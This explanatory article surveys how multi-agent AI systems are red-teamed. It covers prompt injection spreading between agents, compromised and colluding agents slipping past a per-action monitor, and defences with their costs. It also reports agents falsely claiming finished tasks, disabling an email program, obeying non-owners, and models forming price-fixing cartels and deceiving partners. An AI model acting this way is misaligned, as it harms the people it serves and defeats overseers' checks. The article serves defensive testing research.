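To find out whether a group of agents can withstand an attack, testers build a copy of the group and attack it. They need to try several kinds of attack, because a defence that works against one may do nothing against another. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that checks each action an agent takes. It cut the success rate of a single compromised coding agent from 72% to 12%. But two agents secretly working together succeeded 30% of the time with or without the monitor, probably because each of their actions looked harmless on its own.

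ORBIT is open-source software for running such tests. It builds on Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute.

### Choosing the attacker

Suppose the online shop whose 200 refund agents share a file of tips wants to test its system. It first has to decide what the attacker controls.

| Threat | What the attacker controls | In the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | The request | A customer asks the agents to help with a fraud |
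| Prompt injection | Something the agents read | A refund claim contains planted instructions |
| Compromised agent | One agent | One of the agents that write tips works for a thief |
| Collusion | Several agents | Two agents approve false refunds for each other |

The shop also has to decide what the attacker knows, how long the attack lasts and what counts as success. Some runs should have no attacker, since agents can do damage without one, as Anthropic's translating agents did when given contradictory instructions.

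An attack's success can depend heavily on where the attacker inserts it. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested systems in which a planner divides up a task and an executor carries out the steps, so a corrupted plan affects every later step. In a system running on small GPT-5 models, harmful instructions succeeded 82% of the time when added to the planner's input, but 61% when added to the planner's message to the executor. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were much closer, at 89% and 85%.

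These figures apply to an attacker who can already change what passes between the agents. They don't measure how often an outsider would gain that ability.

### Building a copy

The copy should have the same instructions, tools and permissions as the real system, but fake customers and money. It also has to be better contained than OpenAI's hacking test was. Even good containment doesn't protect the data inside. Triedman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that agents on an isolated machine still need their user's passwords, emails and files to do their work, so a test should use fake ones.

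If the real agents will deal with other people's agents, the copy should include them too. *WeClawArena* (2026) is a sandbox for agents that serve different users. In one scenario, agents vote on a trade but must keep their strategies private, and a tester can check whether an attack makes an agent reveal its strategy.

### Changing one thing at a time

Testers then vary the shape of the network, the share of compromised agents, the mix of models and the protocol. If they change only one at a time, they can tell what caused a difference in the results. In their earlier study of architecture, Hagag and colleagues gave GPT-4o agents harmful requests and measured how often each arrangement of agents completed them.

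| Arrangement | Web browsing | Writing code | Using a desktop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator that directs one executor step by step | 3.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator with two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |

Directing each step made browsing safer and coding more dangerous, so a company can't just look up the safest design. The orchestrator with two specialists was nearly four times as likely as a single agent to complete a harmful browsing task, partly because the specialists saw only small, innocent-looking steps. The orchestrator's refusals at the planning stage also fell from 75% to 40%.

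The desktop results are harder to interpret. The same agents completed at most 2% of ordinary desktop tasks, so they may have failed at the harmful ones because they couldn't use the computer. GPT-4o is also more than two years old, but the effect hasn't disappeared with newer models. In Hagag and colleagues' ORBIT experiments, putting Qwen3-235B under an orchestrator raised the success rate of harmful browsing requests from 17% to 36%.

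How far a planted idea spreads also depends on which agents can talk to each other. When Papadopoulos and colleagues let the agent carrying the idea talk to only one member of its coding team, few of the others adopted it, because it could reach them only if that member passed it on.

Testers cannot try every combination of settings. Four network shapes, four proportions of compromised agents, three mixes of models, two protocols, four kinds of attack and five choices of defence make 1,920 combinations, which would take 96,000 runs at 50 runs per combination. ORBIT's published experiments cover about 90 conditions.

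A fair comparison with a single agent gives it the same task, tools and computing budget as the group, and exposes it to the attack as many times as the whole group. If a planted instruction works 10% of the time and five agents each read it once, at least one will follow it 41% of the time. That is about four times the rate for one agent that reads it once, but one agent that reads it five times might do just as badly as the group.

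### Measuring the damage

ORBIT scores each agent 0 if it refused to help the attack, 0.5 if it planned a harmful step and 1 if it carried one out. The average score measures how far the attack spread. If one of five agents carries out a harmful step, two plan one and two refuse, the average is 0.4. The attack counts as a success because at least one agent acted.

Counting refusals alone would be misleading. Triedman and colleagues saw several cases in which a subagent refused to do something harmful, but the orchestrator still got it done by finding another way.

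Counting compromised agents can also miss harm. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) distinguishes infection from cases in which agents that work correctly amplify what one compromised agent wrote. For example, if that agent posts false news about a company, the others may respond sensibly by selling the company's shares, which lowers the price even though only one agent is compromised.

Testers should also record how long the attack ran before anyone noticed, and how much ordinary work the group still completes with its defences on. A shop could prevent refund fraud by refusing every refund, but it would lose customers.

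Small differences between results mean little, because the scoring is imperfect. In ORBIT, the language model that judges what the agents did agreed with a human on 91% of a sample. Three of the defences stopped all 160 requests for malicious code, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of requests that get through runs up to 2.3%. At that upper limit, a service that received 10,000 such requests a day would fulfil 230 of them.

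### When does an attack spread?

An attack that passes from agent to agent grows if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. This average is called the reproduction number, as in the study of disease:

R = k × p,

where k is the number of agents that each compromised agent reaches and p is the chance of success with each. If each reaches 8 others and succeeds 20% of the time, R is 1.6. Starting from one agent, the attack compromises about 290 within ten rounds, provided the group is much larger than that. At 10%, R is 0.8, and the attack dies out after compromising five agents on average, including the first.

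These are averages, and when only one agent is compromised, chance affects whether the attack spreads. If the eight attempts are independent, an attack with an R of 1.6 still dies out about 30% of the time, so a tester who ran it once could easily conclude that the group was safe.

The spread of an attack also depends on how quickly it is detected. At an R of 1.6, an attack stopped after three rounds reaches about 9 agents, while one stopped after six reaches about 43. Slow detection can also push R above 1. If a compromised agent contacts 8 new agents a day and each contact has a 10% chance of success, it compromises 0.8 others on average if it is caught after one day, but 1.6 if it is caught after two.

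Channels that everyone reads are especially dangerous. In the shop, a false tip can reach 199 other agents, so it can spread even if each has only a 0.6% chance of adopting it and passing it on. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* applies the same model to a forum for trading agents. If ten times as many agents read each post, a false tip spreads just as easily even when each agent is ten times as resistant.

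A group that mixes models can be vulnerable even if each model is safe among its own copies. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how to calculate R for such groups from the rate at which each type of agent affects every other type. Suppose that an agent running on model A compromises an average of 0.5 other agents on A and 2 on B, while an agent on B compromises 0.6 on A and 0.4 others on B. The attack would die out in a group running only A or only B. In a mixed group, one agent on A compromises an average of two on B, which together compromise 1.2 on A, so the attack grows. Including the spread within each model, R is about 1.5.

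### From infected images to infected documents

*Agent Smith* (Gu et al., 2024) showed how quickly an attack could spread in a simulation of agents that exchanged images as they chatted in pairs. The attack began with a manipulated image in the albums of 1,024 agents out of a million, and nearly all of the agents were compromised before the 32nd round of chat. The number of compromised agents has to double only about ten times to get from 1,024 to a million.

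*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that text could also copy itself between agents, even when the agents didn't share all their messages. The paper's proposed defence, which tags messages that come from other agents, greatly reduced the spread when combined with existing safeguards.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested newer models in a situation closer to ordinary office life. Each simulated person had a personal assistant with its own memory. The assistants read and wrote documents that their users exchanged, and had no other contact with one another. The researchers planted an instruction in one document and followed it through 36 simulated workplaces and social groups with 3 to 12 assistants each.

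| Model | Assistants that adopted the planted goal | Runs in which it passed through at least four assistants | Chance of adopting it from a contaminated document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 76% | 100% |

The results in the last column are much worse than ordinary tests would suggest. In OpenAI's own tests, planted instructions succeeded against Luna only 2.94% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The two tests measure different things, and it may be easier to get an agent to store a planted goal in memory than to take a harmful action. But the researchers also tuned their attack for each model, and needed 4,002 development runs to find one that worked on Luna. A test with a fixed set of attacks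 is weak evidence of how a model would hold up against an attacker who can keep trying. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, and warn that this doesn't show it is immune.

In larger simulations with 30 assistants, those infected early passed the goal to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others (R). R then fell below 1 as fewer uninfected assistants remained. If R is 2.1, protecting a random 53% of assistants would stop the growth. Screening the most widely read documents might achieve the same with less work, since the most infectious 20% of assistants caused 69% of the spread.

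Resetting an assistant's memory did not end an outbreak, because the assistant could read a contaminated document and adopt the goal again. Slow cleanup also leaves agents open to reinfection. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects that even if operators found and cleaned half of infected agents in each cycle, between 37% and 58% would remain infected. This projection assumes that every agent contacts five others per cycle and that cleaned agents are as vulnerable as before. Removing the source or making agents resistant after cleaning would change the result.

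The attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* also benefited from weak defaults. The software that ran the assistants didn't screen what they stored in memory and let them contact any public server. Limiting them to approved servers would have blocked the attack used in the main experiments. An off-the-shelf classifier caught every infected memory from the main attack but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones that resembled instructions.

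### What defences achieve and what they cost

The ORBIT experiments compared several defences under the same conditions. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Defence | One compromised coding agent | Two colluding coding agents | Harmful browsing requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72% | 30% | 36% |
| Safety instructions | 64% | 40% | 7% |
| Monitor that judges each action | 12% | 30% | 10% |
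| Guardian that also remembers earlier actions | 12% | 34% | 9% |
| Separate model that reads untrusted text | 48% | 24% | 9% |

The differences in the collusion column are too small to distinguish from chance. Safety instructions stopped most harmful browsing requests but had no measurable effect on a compromised agent.

The separate reading model resembles the information-flow rules that keep planted text away from an agent's plans. It was the only defence that measurably reduced ordinary coding performance, by 9.2 percentage points, because its summaries lost useful details. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and usually recovered. A compromised agent might also get past the monitor by trying again. These experiments used fixed attacks, so they probably overstate how well the defences work.

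*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents and found that combining four defences cut the average success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. If an agent had a 4.2% chance of passing an attack on to each agent it reached, R would be about 0.3 for an agent that reached 8 others, but 1.3 for one that reached 30. The average also somewhat understates the risk, since a real attacker would choose the attack that worked best.

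Defences can also make agents worse at working together, which Peigné and colleagues (2025) called the "multi-agent security tax". They tried a "vaccination" that gives agents false memories of handling malicious messages safely. It reduced the spread of harmful instructions, but the agents tended to cooperate less well. An agent that has learned to distrust unusual messages will presumably reject some legitimate ones too.

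Within each family of models that Dong and colleagues tested, the systems that did better on ordinary tasks were also easier to attack, perhaps because they were better at following any instruction. But the pattern comes from only three combinations of models per family, so it may not hold generally.

### Letting people try to break the system

Automated tests can measure how often a known attack works, but they are less likely to find a failure that nobody anticipated. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and control of their own virtual machines, and they could talk to people and other agents on the messaging service Discord.

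The researchers documented eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. One agent was supposed to keep something confidential but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the information was gone. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't, so a test that relied on the agents' own reports would have counted these failures as successes.

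Some attacks failed. For example, an agent refused to help forge the sender of an email, and agents consulted one another about suspicious requests.

The study was exploratory, so it doesn't show how common the failures are. The agents rarely acted without a person prompting them, partly because their scheduling software was unreliable. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents handle manipulative people than of what a group does when left alone for days.

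### What developers test before release

Developers describe their tests in system cards, documents they publish alongside new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers safeguards against misuse, user wellbeing, honesty, safety when the model acts as an agent, and alignment. OpenAI also trains models to attack its other models. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes one such attacker, which the company uses to find weaknesses before wider deployment because its latest models had already mastered common tests. The attacker's direct attempts now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, but in OpenAI's tests, attacks that hide instructions in web pages, emails and other material succeed 3.77% of the time.

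A model can pass such tests and still behave badly towards other agents. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines at the same location and are told to do whatever it takes to make money. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices, as Futurism reported. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the later Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models.

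The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap this large would occur about 10% of the time even if the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, so it is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that Fable 5 is more inclined to do so.

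Newer models have also learned to cheat their partners. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to sell drinks for at least $2.15 and then charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Claude recognised that fixing prices might violate US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar schemes.

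When an agent breaks a cartel by deceiving its partners, customers benefit from lower prices, but the agent has also shown that it is willing to deceive. A test that recorded only prices would miss this, and measuring only honesty between agents might favour a loyal cartel member, so developers have to decide whose interests to measure.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also includes Vending-Bench results. In its card for the next versions, released in September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company said it did so because it was less certain after recent incidents in hacking tests. Outside testing by METR was consistent with Anthropic's assessment.

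### How well do simulations predict real use?

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, recommends testing groups of agents in stages, each allowing slightly more exposure to real harm. It also recommends combining evidence from sources such as simulations, attacks by testers and observations of real use. The shop could begin with invented customers, then let agents recommend refunds to real customers while staff make the decisions, and finally let a few agents pay small refunds themselves.

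Later stages of testing can find failures that earlier ones miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, which the company first released only to some of its own staff. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before letting staff use the model again.

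Simulations can exaggerate the danger if they push agents harder than real users would, as the instructions in Vending-Bench probably do. They can also understate it if real attackers adapt, or if agents behave better because they suspect a test. Agents can sometimes recognise a test, as OpenAI's did with ExploitGym.

A cautious pilot test can also be too small to show whether an attack would spread. Suppose each of the shop's agents has a 3.77% chance of adopting a planted tip and passing it on, the rate at which hidden instructions succeeded against Sol. In a pilot with 20 agents sharing one file, R would be about 0.7 and every attack would die out. With all 200 agents, R would be 7.5, so an attack could spread.

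The shop could instead use the pilot to measure how many agents read each tip and how often they act on it, and then estimate R for the full system. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* warns that R can't be taken directly from a benchmark, because repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can change it. The shop would need to measure both again as it added agents, and whenever it changed the model or let more agents read the file.
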